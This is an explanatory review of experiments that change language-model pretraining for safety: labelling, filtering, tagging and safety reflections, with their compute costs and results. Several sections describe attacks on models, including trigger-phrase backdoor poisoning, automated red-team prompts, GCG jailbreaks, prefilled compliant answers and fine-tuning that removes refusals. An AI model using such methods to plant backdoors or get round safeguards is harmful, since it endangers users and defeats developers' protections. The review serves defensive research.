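# Alignment experiments that changed pretraining: what they found, at what scale and at what cost

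## What counts as a pretraining-scale alignment experiment, and how is its cost measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights that store what it has learned. A small research model has around a hundred million parameters, while a large commercial model has many billions. Alignment research tries to make these models behave as their developers and users intend. Most of this research adjusts a model already trained on general text. A handful of research groups have instead changed the general text itself, or the way the model learns from it.

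### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, they run a huge body of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjust its parameters to make each actual next token slightly more probable. Midtraining is a shorter period of the same next-token training on selected, higher-quality text, usually while the size of the adjustments (the learning rate) falls quickly. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls the same stage "annealing". The result is a base model, which continues documents but has no settled role as an assistant. Post-training gives it that role through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and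 often reinforcement learning.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining, 50 billion for midtraining and about 4 billion for supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made up less than one per cent of the total.

A pretraining-scale alignment experiment changes the text or objective used to train a base model and measures how the change affects the resulting model's behaviour or safety. Post-training research is cheap partly because researchers can test many ideas starting from the same base model. Experiments on pretraining data can't share a base model so easily. For example, to find out whether the virology papers in a corpus made a model better at virology, researchers can't reliably subtract those papers from the finished parameters, because every later adjustment built on the earlier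 ones. The direct test is to train the model again without the papers and compare the results, so each condition needs its own training run.

Four kinds make up most of this literature.

- Preference labelling: Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence or line of the training text automatically, for instance for insults, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it.
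- Filtering: O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology, the kind that serves medicine and weapons alike, before the model could learn from them.
- Poisoning: Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, took the attacker's side and planted documents that teach a model to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, a method that Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended to agents that run commands on a user's machine.
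- Added documents about AI behaviour: Tice and colleagues mixed in synthetic articles and stories about AI systems acting well or badly, while Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents.

### Controls and seeds

All of these depend on a control run, a model trained in the same way without the intervention. Keeping everything else equal is hard because a filter shortens the corpus, and a model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. For the weaker of their two main filters, they also replaced the removed midtraining documents with biology-related ones that a classifier had cleared, which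 kept the share of science roughly constant.

Minder and colleagues matched their runs more strictly. Their filtered run keeps the harmful documents in place but switches off learning on them, so its batches are identical to the control's. Tice and colleagues' main runs with added documents also put the rest of the data in a different order, which they mention as a possible cause of small fluctuations in capability.

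Chance alone can also produce a gap between an intervention and its control. A run begins from random parameters set by a number called the seed, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce somewhat different models. Repeating each run with several seeds helps separate the intervention's effect from chance, but it multiplies the compute required. Souly and colleagues trained 24 configurations (eight combinations of model and dataset size, each with three amounts of poison) with three seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

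Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat training with different seeds at 6.9 billion parameters. Their error bars come from asking the questions in eight different formats, so they measure sensitivity to wording, not variation between training runs. They cite other work that found training dynamics surprisingly stable across seeds, which is somewhat reassuring, though it concerns training in general and not these particular test scores. Relying on a single seed makes a difference of two or three percentage points uncertain, but is a much smaller concern when the difference is thirty points.

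### Where the run starts

A run from scratch starts with random parameters and can include the intervention from the first token. This is the cleanest and most expensive design.

A resumed run continues training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, under changed conditions. For one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published code and intermediate checkpoints. They started from the halfway point, 71,000 batches in, and trained on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text for as little as 100 steps, less than a thousandth of a full run. They chose this approach because of the cost of full pretraining, and left open whether resuming reproduces the dynamics of a run from scratch. Korbak and colleagues used checkpoints to compare early and late feedback on the same total amount of text. They took ordinary runs at 50% and 90%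 of the training data and switched to preference-based training for the remainder.

Late-stage experiments change only the end of base-model training. In one version, Tice and colleagues added about 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining only. In another, they used a form of continued pretraining, training the finished base model on a further billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. Both versions can branch from one shared pretraining checkpoint, which avoids repeating the most expensive training. But if a late dose of documents works, that is weak evidence of what the same documents would have done when scattered through the whole corpus, because text may have more influence when it comes last.

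### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. For the networks in question a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the 6 has a simple origin, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, spells out. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum: two operations per parameter per token. To learn from the prediction it must then work backwards. One calculation finds how the error depends on the parameters, another how it depends on the intermediate values inside the network, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. That makes 2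 + 2 + 2 = 6.

Korbak and colleagues trained a model of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, so

6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × (3.32 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The rule ignores the extra computation for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, and this computation grows with the length of the passage. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues, with passages of 2,048 tokens, the fuller formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* adds only about 4%. In small models, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) can be a large share of the parameters. Papers differ on whether to count them, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving them out biases estimates for small models.

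The largest departure from the 6ND rule in these experiments comes from an engineering choice. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32ND, chiefly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate values and recomputing them during the backward pass. This repeats one forward pass, which raises the factor from 6 to 8. Their appendix lists the backward pass as 2ND, evidently an error for 4ND, since the formula beside it uses the usual 6. The run took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 2.26 × 10²² under the 6ND rule.

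### How many tokens for how many parameters?

With compute fixed, a larger model means less text, since doubling N halves the D that the budget can pay for. A model that is too big for its budget sees too little text, and one that is too small cannot make use of all it sees. The usual way to find the balance is to fit the loss, a measure of prediction error, with a formula of the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

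and then choose the N and D that minimise L while 6ND stays equal to the budget. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove; the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. DeepMind researchers who did this in 2022 arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the ratio took the name of their model, Chinchilla. Under it D is 20N, so compute is 120N², and a model twice as large costs four times as much. For the main runs of Souly and colleagues, which follow the ratio, going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters multiplies the compute for a single run by about 470.

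A Chinchilla-optimal model reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but it would still improve with more training. A company that will run a model billions of times would rather train a smaller one for longer. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production systems are trained on hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter.

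Safety researchers also exceed the Chinchilla ratio, because a small model needs the extra text before it can do anything worth testing. O'Brien and colleagues trained until their unfiltered model correctly answered half the questions on a four-option biology test, which took 80 tokens per parameter, four times the ratio. Minder and colleagues used roughly three times the ratio for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and eight times for a 3-billion-parameter one. The amount of training text affects how results should be interpreted as well as what they cost, because an effect that appears at 20 tokens per parameter could fade or grow under the much longer training of a commercial model. Souly and colleagues checked part of that range by also training their two smaller model sizes on half and double the optimal amount of text.

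### From FLOP to GPU-hours to money

Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one of them reserved for one hour. The conversion is

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

with the speed in operations per second. Nvidia gives its H100 chip a peak of 989 trillion operations per second at the precision common in training. Real runs fall well short, because chips wait for memory and for one another. O'Brien and colleagues measured an average of 558 trillion, a utilisation of 56%. Dividing 3.14 × 10²² by that speed gives their published figure of 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s.

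However, a utilisation figure gives a sound estimate only when paired with the right FLOP count, and this run has three defensible figures. The 56% counts the repeated forward passes as useful work. Combining it with plain 6ND would give about 11,300 hours, which is too low by more than a quarter. Measured against 6ND, the run used only about 41% of the chip's peak. The paper also reports 70%, measured against a lower maximum that engineers have found achievable in practice.

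Training runs that use equal FLOP can take different numbers of GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues put each of their runs at about 20,000 H100-hours, more than in *Deep Ignorance*, even though the model size was the same and the number of tokens nearly so. The difference suggests slower throughput or a broader definition of what counts as part of a run.

Running time also depends on the chip. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a model of 31 million parameters took 350 hours on Nvidia's A100 and 1,170 on the older 2080 Ti, a gaming card. A model less than half that size took 320 hours on the A100, presumably because such models are too small to use a large chip fully. By the formula, Korbak and colleagues' 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would take under two hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, but a real run would probably take longer.

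An experiment's dollar cost is its GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly price, and the price is the less stable of the two. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports renting an H100 at $3.03 an hour, at which 15,632 hours would cost about $47,000. The same project paid for roughly 190 hours of idle time, restarts and failed launches on top of 112 productive hours, and a FLOP count would leave out those 190 hours. O'Brien and colleagues bought their compute under a $476,000 contract that covered all of the project's pretraining runs, so that total is not the price of any one model. Tice and colleagues used a public supercomputing centre in Bristol, so a dollar figure for their work is an estimate of what the hours would have cost on the market.

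6ND omits some of the compute and money that an experiment uses. Korbak and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes for every combination of task and training method, and each trial was a separate training run. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, partly with commercial models priced by the token. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their most compute-intensive filter added 0.83% to the FLOP of one training run, but an end-to-end filtering pass took about a day and a half on 80 reserved H100s. That is some 2,900 GPU-hours, or 18% of the hours of a training run. Much of the reserved GPU time probably went unused, because the first stage of the filter is a keyword search that runs on ordinary processors. The filtered data from one pass can also be used to train several models.

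## Does labelling text by human preference during pretraining make a better-behaved model?

A model trained to predict web text learns to produce what the web contains, including insults, leaked phone numbers and sloppy code. Deleting such text before training also removes everything else those documents could have taught, and leaves the model with few examples of what to avoid. Labelling keeps the text but marks the parts people would object to, so that the model can be asked for only the other kind when it is in use. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 on models with 124 million parameters, and two groups of experiments at 1.7 billion parameters have since extended the idea.

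### Three tasks and an automatic judge

Korbak and colleagues studied three kinds of unwanted output, which were toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks PEP8, the language's style guide. Software scored all the text. For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify, trained mostly on short online comments, estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. A detector called Scrubadub counted items of personal information per character, using fixed patterns for items such as email addresses and card numbers, and a language-processing tool for names. A standard code checker counted style violations in each line. The reward R for a segment (a sentence or a line) is the negative of its score, so the highest possible reward is zero.

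The training text for each task was 3.32 billion tokens long. It came from a public mixture of web and other documents for the first two tasks and from Python files on GitHub for the third. After training, the researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and ran the same detectors over them. The average detector score is the model's misalignment score, and lower is better. To measure general ability, they used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to compare each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, a model about 1,400 times larger, on text that GPT-3 had written. For code they used Codex, a relative of GPT-3, instead. The researchers point out that this measure slightly favours ordinary training, because GPT-3 was trained that way.

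### How conditional training works

In conditional training, the marker in front of a segment is "good" if its reward reaches a threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. The markers are two new entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then trains on the marked text in the usual way. For a document with segments x¹ … xⁿ and markers c¹ … cⁿ, training maximises

log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence.

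Take an invented passage of three sentences: "The bus was late again. The driver is a worthless idiot. We got home at nine." Suppose the classifier gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.0002, 0.98 and 0.0003. The threshold that Korbak and colleagues settled on for toxicity, read as a probability, was 0.00056, so the markers are good, bad, good. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for the sentences, the objective splits into

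log π(good) + log π(s₁ | good) + log π(bad | good, s₁) + log π(s₂ | good, s₁, bad) + …

The model learns what kind of text follows each marker by being trained to predict the sentences, and it learns to tell from the text so far whether an objectionable sentence comes next by being trained to predict the markers. The insult stays in the training data, so the model can still learn grammar and facts from it, but it always appears after the "bad" marker.

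To generate text, the researchers give the model the "good" marker and let it continue. For toxicity and personal information, they then set the probability of both markers to zero, so the first marker has to steer the entire sample. For code, they block only the "bad" marker, let the model write "good" before each new line, and remove the markers afterwards. They also left about 1% of sentences unmarked during training, because this brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 with almost no worsening of its behaviour.

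The threshold for "bad" is strict. A sentence that the classifier rates 99.9% likely to be harmless still counts as bad, because its toxicity probability of 0.001 is above the threshold of 0.00056. "Good" therefore means something like "plainly harmless", which may partly explain why the method works as well as it does.

### The rivals

The researchers compared conditional training with ordinary training and four other ways to use the same scores. Filtering drops every document whose average reward is too low and repeats the rest until the model has seen the full number of tokens. Unlikelihood training trains normally on good segments, but for each token in a bad segment it maximises α·log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, which pushes p down. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), so that text with a worse reward counts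 for less. Advantage-weighted regression replaces R with R − V, where V is the model's running estimate of the reward, learned alongside the text. The constants α and β control how strongly the scores affect training.

| Objective | Effect on unwanted output | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Best on toxicity; beaten only by filtering on Python style | Close to ordinary training, except on writing working code |
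| Filtering | Best or second best on every task | Largest loss of any method on personal information and Python style |
| Unlikelihood | Large drop in toxicity, small drops elsewhere | Poor on toxicity, good on personal information |
| Reward-weighted regression | Slight improvement | Significant loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Slight improvement | Significant loss |

The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training, a factor of about thirteen, and was still falling when training ended. Across the three tasks, only conditional training was never beaten by another method on both behaviour and closeness to GPT-3 at once.

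Closeness to GPT-3 is an indirect measure of ability, so the researchers also ran ordinary benchmarks. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which they fine-tuned each model separately, the conditionally trained toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-information model 72.5, against 72.1 for ordinary training. Both gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. Reward-weighted regression on toxicity averaged only 58.2.

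HumanEval, a benchmark that tests short programs written by the model, was the exception. Every method that used feedback did worse on it than ordinary training, though filtering caught up when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Both weighted-regression methods matched or beat conditional training. So training for tidy code made models somewhat worse at writing correct code, at least in models this small.

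### Early feedback, or simply more of it?

Labelling text during pretraining is only worthwhile if it works better than using the same labels at the end of training. The researchers tested this with runs that switched to feedback after 50% or 90% of the training text. For personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for feedback over the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 for feedback over roughly the last 300 million. (The paper gives this last length as 300 million tokens in its description of the set-up, 330 million in the plot captions, and 3.3 billion, which is the whole training run, in the sentence that reports the score.) The researchers call early feedback two to three times as effective as the shortest period of feedback, though the scores for the two differ by a factor of about 1.8.

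The late versions were at a disadvantage because they had to learn two vocabulary entries that the model had never seen, and both behaviour and capability dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. But even the shorter run devoted a tenth of training to feedback, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% in the fine-tuning studies that the researchers cite. More fundamentally, a model with feedback from the start also gets more feedback in total. The experiment therefore shows that labelling all the text works better than labelling only the last part, but not whether the advantage comes from starting early or from having more labelled text. The researchers describe the result in terms of quantity.

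They also tried reinforcement learning for the late stage but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Early feedback therefore beat a "standard practice" that was not the multi-stage post-training commercial assistants now receive. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) makes the modest claim that feedback from the start "tends to be more effective" than feedback only during supervised fine-tuning.

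### Under attack

To test how each model responded to attempts to draw out bad behaviour, which unprompted samples don't show, the researchers had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, write prompts likely to provoke it. In each round, InstructGPT received four earlier prompts, chosen with a strong bias towards those that had worked, and wrote twenty new ones. The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model and task.

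On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models scored up to an order of magnitude better than ordinary ones throughout the attack. On personal information, the conditionally trained model took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. Labelling slowed the attack, but every model's score was still rising at the tenth round, so the data give no sign that the attack would have stopped working.

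The conditional model's advantage is less consistent on the strongest individual prompts than on the averages. On toxicity, the strongest prompt listed for the ordinary model drew an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for unlikelihood training, the most robust method on this task. On personal information, the conditional model did worse, scoring 0.058 against the ordinary model's 0.036, and was weakest on short lists of made-up email addresses. It also did worse on Python style, scoring 0.71 against 0.41.

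The experiment has other limits. The models were tiny and could barely attempt the tasks people now use language models for. The same detectors labelled the training text and scored the results, so a model that had learned the quirks of Detoxify would score the same as one that had learned to be civil. Scrubadub counts any mention of a person, place or organisation as personal information, which is broader than what most people mean by a privacy leak. The models also had no post-training, so it is unclear whether the advantage would have survived it or mattered after it.

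PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023, was the first sign that the method might carry over to a commercial model. Korbak and colleagues mention that its developers got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data, which would make labelling cheaper and easier to adopt. However, their remark is a single sentence without a model size, token count or score, so it is little more than a report that the technique worked in a larger model.

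### What filtering toxic text takes away

The case for labelling depends on the claim that simply deleting unwanted text does harm. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found early evidence that it does. Models trained on text with the toxic part removed generated less toxic language, but they were also worse at identifying it. The effect appeared in two different web corpora.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed a mechanism. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share directions in its activation space. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, the researchers found that a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with unrelated features, and that the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. So if toxicity is rare in the data, pushing a model away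 from it also pushes the model away from other concepts.

They then tested the idea on Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept a clean web corpus fixed and added text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, at shares from 0% to 25%, for totals of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each configuration with two seeds. Each run finished within 12 hours on 16 H100s, which is at most 192 GPU-hours per model.

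More 4chan text made the base models more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models during generation, toxicity first fell and then rose again as the share of 4chan text grew, so some exposure made the behaviour easier to remove. They steered by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction. The models' activations offer modest support for this finding. Simple classifiers applied to the activations were about one percentage point more accurate on average after training with 4chan text, and the gain was concentrated in a small number of highly accurate heads, which are the ones that steering uses.

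This supports keeping toxic text, but not labelling it. Li and colleagues report that training on unlabelled text and then steering the model gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than MEDA and INST, two schemes that annotate pretraining sentences with their toxicity. They compared models with one billion parameters trained on about 20 billion tokens, and the best use of toxic text may well differ in a model trained for thirty times as long.

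### Tags and rewritten text at 1.7 billion parameters

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested the idea at a more useful scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 2,500 times as much as one of the 2023 models. They wanted a model that would not help with harmful requests, which is a broader goal than reducing toxicity.

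The researchers scored how unsafe web text was from 0 (harmless) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores. They then treated the unsafe text in several ways.

- For text with scores of 1 to 3, a language model rewrote each passage with context and warnings. One example turns the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Text with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other party declines and explains why. A further step turned these dialogues into short educational articles about the ethics involved.
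- In unsafe text, they inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contains the tag.

The tag is used differently from the markers of 2023. A decoding procedure called SafeBeam treats it as a warning sign, and the model is not prompted for untagged text. SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations. At each step, it checks how probable the tag is as the next token in each candidate, discards the half where the tag is most probable, and continues with the most likely of the rest.

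The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Immediately after post-training that included safety examples, the rate was near zero for every model, regardless of how it was pretrained. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. This kind of fine-tuning is known to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

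| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| … plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 20.0% |
| … plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The second row is a problem for filtering, because removing everything with a hint of harm made the model five points easier to attack. The researchers suggest that a model never trained on unsafe material has not learned how to respond to it. A difference in general ability can't explain the result, since the model trained on the safest text averaged 42.7% over nine standard benchmarks and the one trained on raw text averaged 42.8%. A five-point gap between two pretraining runs is not overwhelming evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the loss of toxicity detection that *A Pretrainer's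 Guide to Training Data* reports.

Rewriting and adding text, without any tags, produced most of the improvement, lowering the rate from 43.8% to 20.0%. The last step, from 20.0% to 8.4%, combines the tags with a new way of generating text, and the tags have little effect without it. Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, and got about 30%, against 8% with tags in pretraining. They take this as proof that the tags have to come early. But if "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as the wording suggests, part of that gap is due to the rewritten and added text, which had already lowered the rate to 20% without tags.

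Still, the experiment fills one of the gaps left in 2023 by including ordinary post-training. Users would have noticed no difference between the freshly tuned assistants, but the pretraining changes made good behaviour more durable.

### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested the effect of timing, which the 2023 experiment had not separated from that of quantity. It kept the model size, the 600 billion tokens and the data sources fixed, and varied only when the rewritten text, refusals and tagged text entered the mix: at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the model trained only on safe text.

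Training on safe text throughout gave the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. This matches the earlier finding about filtering, but it isn't independent confirmation because the people and datasets overlap. The base models were safest when the interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting from the first token was best. That makes sense, because SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and an earlier start gives that link longer to form. Simple classifiers on the model's activations also separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly when tagging began at the start.

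Even with the decoding method held fixed, the best time to start the interventions depended on whether the user was attacking the model. Under SafeBeam, models with a delayed start were more robust than those with interventions from the first token against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Under ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference to robustness against GCG.

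This need not contradict Korbak and colleagues' finding that using feedback throughout training worked better than adding it later, because the two experiments delayed different things. Korbak and colleagues' late-feedback models spent the first half or more of training on unlabelled raw text, including insults, so they saw harmful material before any labels marked it as harmful. Sam and colleagues trained their models on safe text during that period, which delayed the harmful material itself.

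The old confound also remains in part, because a model that starts the interventions later sees fewer tokens of them. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that safety did not simply rise with the amount, since the middle settings often beat the earliest one. But there could still be a best amount that 20% happened to be near. The error bars come from five rounds of sampling from the same finished models, so they don't measure how far two pretraining runs with different seeds would differ. Using the interventions from the start did not lower the average benchmark score, which was 37.2%, compared with 36.1% without them.

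### A verdict after every passage

In all these schemes, the label's position determines how a model can use it. A marker before a sentence lets the user request a kind of text, while tags scattered through the text give the decoder a warning signal. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Tsinghua University, puts the label after the text, as a judgement on what the model has just read or written.

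Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into pieces of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters labels each piece "safe", or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and the label is inserted right after the piece. An end-of-document marker follows each unsafe label. A model trained on this text learns to label its own output at regular intervals and to stop after an unsafe label, without special decoding. The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a sixth as many as Maini and colleagues used. The researchers repeated the experiment with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

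They first argue against relying on safe data. In an artificial world of drugs and their effects, they trained small models on statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which a patient might need to know, and removed every statement that went from effect to drug, which would tell a poisoner what to use. The models inferred the removed statements anyway. When the researchers supplied the opening of a compliant answer, the model trained on filtered data gave the harmful information 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings raised these rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome prevented this, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With reflections, the model gave the harmful information 7.6% of the time before the fine-tuning and 2.2% after, and accuracy was 75.0%. The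 artificial world was designed to demonstrate the problem, and real knowledge is seldom so easy to invert, but the experiment shows that the inference is possible.

With real text, the researchers tested reflections in pretraining and in post-training separately, which directly tests whether pretraining matters. These are the rates of unsafe compliance at 1.7 billion parameters.

| Reflections added in | Answer opened by the attacker | GCG attack (AdvBench requests) |
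|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Labels in pretraining alone did not help, and on one measure the model did much worse than with no labels. The model lost the habit once post-training used a different format. Most of the gain came from post-training, and pretraining then cut the remaining failures by more than half. The pretrained version recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% without that pretraining, but also raised slightly more false alarms. General benchmark performance barely changed, at 46.8% compared with 47.6% for the model without reflections.

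The Tsinghua group also report far better results than those of the model released by Maini and colleagues. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, that model complied in more than 75% of cases, and in more than 60% even with SafeBeam. The two models differ in training data, post-training and the amount of text, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the table above about which kind of label is better.

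Using reflections in both pretraining and post-training gave the lowest attack rates at every model size up to 4 billion parameters. But as models grew, those with reflections only in post-training became better at recognising unsafe text quickly, and part of the pretraining advantage shrank. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need reflections only in a late portion of the pretraining text, similar to PaLM 2, where a fraction of the data was enough. Nobody has published a test of whether either trend holds near the size of a commercial model.

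The protection against fine-tuning also depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning process and the prompt. In the main tests, the developer adds about 30 examples from the model's original instruction tuning to the customer's data, and adds a token to the prompt that starts the reflection. With these measures, unsafe compliance was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, as when anyone can download the model's parameters, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5%. Labelled text teaches a model what harmful content is as well as when to avoid it, so a user who can retrain the model can remove the avoidance without removing that knowledge.

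## Does removing hazardous biology text keep a model ignorant of it?

The reasoning for removing hazardous text before training is that someone who can retrain a model can undo its refusals but cannot extract facts it never learned. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify their parameters, and the developers cannot take them back. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the most fully documented test of the idea in 2025.

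### Two filters

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of English web text (about 410 million documents), and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. Half of the midtraining text came from the same web source, and the rest was mostly instruction examples, academic papers and Wikipedia. They included more science than is usual in midtraining so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for a filter to make a measurable difference.

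The first filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To compile it, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology and then judge the relevance of each term on its own. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a labelled collection of biology papers. A document with two or more listed terms fails the filter, as did 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining ones.

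The list is crude and even includes "bioinformatics". On a test set of papers and web pages, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

A second stage can clear some of the documents that the blocklist flagged by mistake. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model built for classifying text, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to prepare the classifier for other forms the same knowledge takes on the web. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk has more than about a 1% probability of being relevant. Even at this threshold, it cleared nearly half of the midtraining documents that the blocklist had flagged,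 leaving 4.96% of all midtraining documents to remove.

The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist throughout. The "weak filter" does the same for pretraining but adds the classifier for midtraining, so the two main filtered models differ only in their last 50 billion tokens. All the models trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Specialists wrote its 1,273 four-option questions, which cover topics such as virology, genetic methods and the history of bioterrorism. The questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless by itself. A low score suggests that a model lacks this background, but a high score doesn't show that it could help anyone build a weapon, which would also take practical and planning skills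 that the questions don't test.

The benchmark is flawed because a model can do well on it without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers gave three larger models the options without the questions, the models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time.

To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868 "robust" ones. They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, in which the model sees only the question. The researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. The model can't compare the options with one another, so most of the usual tricks for multiple-choice tests no longer help.

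### Scores before any attack

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Robust multiple choice | Fill-in | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
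| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

On the fill-in questions, filtering lowered the score to chance. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points, and the strong filter removed 7.6 of them, or about 42%. The remaining advantage may come from general biology knowledge that helps a model rule out options. It may also come from shortcuts left in the test, because the clean-up removed a question only if all three larger models guessed its answer.

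The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. Better-trained models of similar size score higher on the same questions (46% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). A stronger model might still score somewhat above chance after filtering that leaves a weak one at chance.

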